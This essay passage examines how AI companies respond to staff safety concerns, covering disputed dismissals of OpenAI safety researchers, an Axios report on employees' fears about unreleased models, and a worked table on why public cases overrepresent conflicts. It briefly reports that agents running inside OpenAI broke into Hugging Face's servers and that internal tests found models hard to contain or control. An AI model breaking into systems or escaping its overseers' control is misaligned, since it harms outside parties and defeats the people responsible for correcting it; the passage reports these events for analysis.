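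The dispute is over why OpenAI dismissed them, not whether it had the authority to do so. A company that has just had a serious security breach has good reason to control information about its weaknesses, which attackers or competitors could exploit. It also has a commercial reason to control what an outside investigator learns about an embarrassing incident. The same policy on sensitive information serves both purposes, so its existence can't show which one motivated the dismissals.

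An independent investigator would need to know what the researchers sent, what permission they had, and how OpenAI had treated comparable breaches unrelated to safety. If the company had dismissed people in 90% of those comparable cases and judged each researcher separately, the chance of it dismissing all three would be 0.9³, or 73%, so the dismissals would need little explanation. If it had dismissed people in only 10% of cases, the chance would be 0.1% with separate judgements, or 10% if a single decision covered all three. Either figure would suggest that something besides the breach had counted against them.

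The effect on colleagues doesn't depend on who is right about the dismissals. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about them, inside and outside the company, had weakened a culture that encouraged open disagreement about safety. Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, also reported this concern. The concern is plausible because researchers at other companies told interviewers that layoffs of ethics staff had made them less willing to raise harms.

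OpenAI's lack of detail could make the effect worse. Employees who know that a colleague lost his job over contact with METR, but not which message broke the rules, may avoid METR altogether instead of only avoiding similar messages. OpenAI may have had legal or privacy reasons for not discussing individuals, but it could still publish examples of what staff may tell an outside evaluator.

The shelved model and the dismissals seem to conflict, but one explanation could account for both. OpenAI may respond to concerns raised through its own tests but be much less tolerant of information that leaves the company without its approval. If so, employees could safely report a dangerous model to Jain's team but would run a risk if they thought the team or its superiors had made the wrong decision. Two cases are too few to establish this pattern, but records of internal safety reports could be used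 to test part of it. If reports fell after October while automated monitoring detected as many problems as before, that would suggest employees had become more reluctant to speak up.

### Fears about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Internal tests had shown that the models were difficult to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

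Sources with direct knowledge of the issue told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Several employees thought their executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

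On this evidence, the staff do anticipate harm, and they discuss it with one another and with reporters. But they doubt whether their concern will affect decisions, which depends on executives' authority and on what the companies stand to earn. The report can't show that the doubt is justified, because it records fears about choices that executives hadn't yet made. It also can't show how many of the two dozen sources' colleagues agree with them, especially since worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones. An outside body could survey all technical staff anonymously on whether they would release a particular model under the current safeguards, and publish the result. To test the fear about profits, it would also need to know how often executives had overruled safety staff's recommendations, and how much money was at stake each time.

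The debate also shows why postponed launches are an imperfect measure of whether a company acts on concerns. Some people at both companies have discussed keeping the strongest models for internal use. An outsider counting releases would record this as caution, even though a model can do damage without being released. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers were running inside OpenAI, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Researchers studying these companies would also have to count training runs that managers delayed and limits they placed on what a model could do internally.

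These employees mostly worried about losing control of very capable systems, so their fears provide little evidence of how either company handles more ordinary harms.

### Harms that never became news

Several newspapers might report it if the company fired the researcher on the age-estimation team for sending the eleven cases to a disability charity, but none would report it if she persuaded her colleagues to offer users a second way to prove their age.

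Conflicts are easier for outsiders to see because they give people a reason to talk, and often documents to show a reporter. When a team quietly fixes a problem, nobody is left aggrieved, and the company may not want to publicise it because that would reveal it had nearly released something harmful and might give lawyers or competitors something to use. Concerns that a team quietly drops are also hard to see, at least until somebody is harmed.

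The distortion can be large. Suppose that employees at a group of companies raise 100 serious concerns in a year.

| What happens to the concern | Number | Chance that outsiders hear of it | Expected public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team fixes the problem quietly | 60 | 1% | 0.6 |
| The team drops the concern quietly | 30 | 2% | 0.6 |
| An open conflict follows | 10 | 50% | 5 |

Open conflicts would make up about 81% of the public cases but only 10% of the concerns. Quiet fixes, the usual outcome, would make up about 10% of the public cases. If the numbers in the second column were different, the same few news stories could come from companies that drop most of the concerns they receive. Public cases therefore can't show how often concerns lead to action.

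Companies' own accounts have the opposite bias to news reports. The study of Microsoft describes a programme that the company was willing to show to outsiders, and it lists products that improved but none for which the programme failed. Reading company accounts alongside news reports doesn't cancel the two biases, because both kinds of source leave out ordinary decisions.

Aviation has a partial remedy in a confidential reporting system run by NASA. Pilots and other aviation staff in the United States can report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which neither employs nor regulates them, and it publishes what it learns without identifying them. Technology workers could report concerns, and how their team responded, to a similar body. This would still depend on people choosing to report, and a company would have to promise not to treat a report as a leak.
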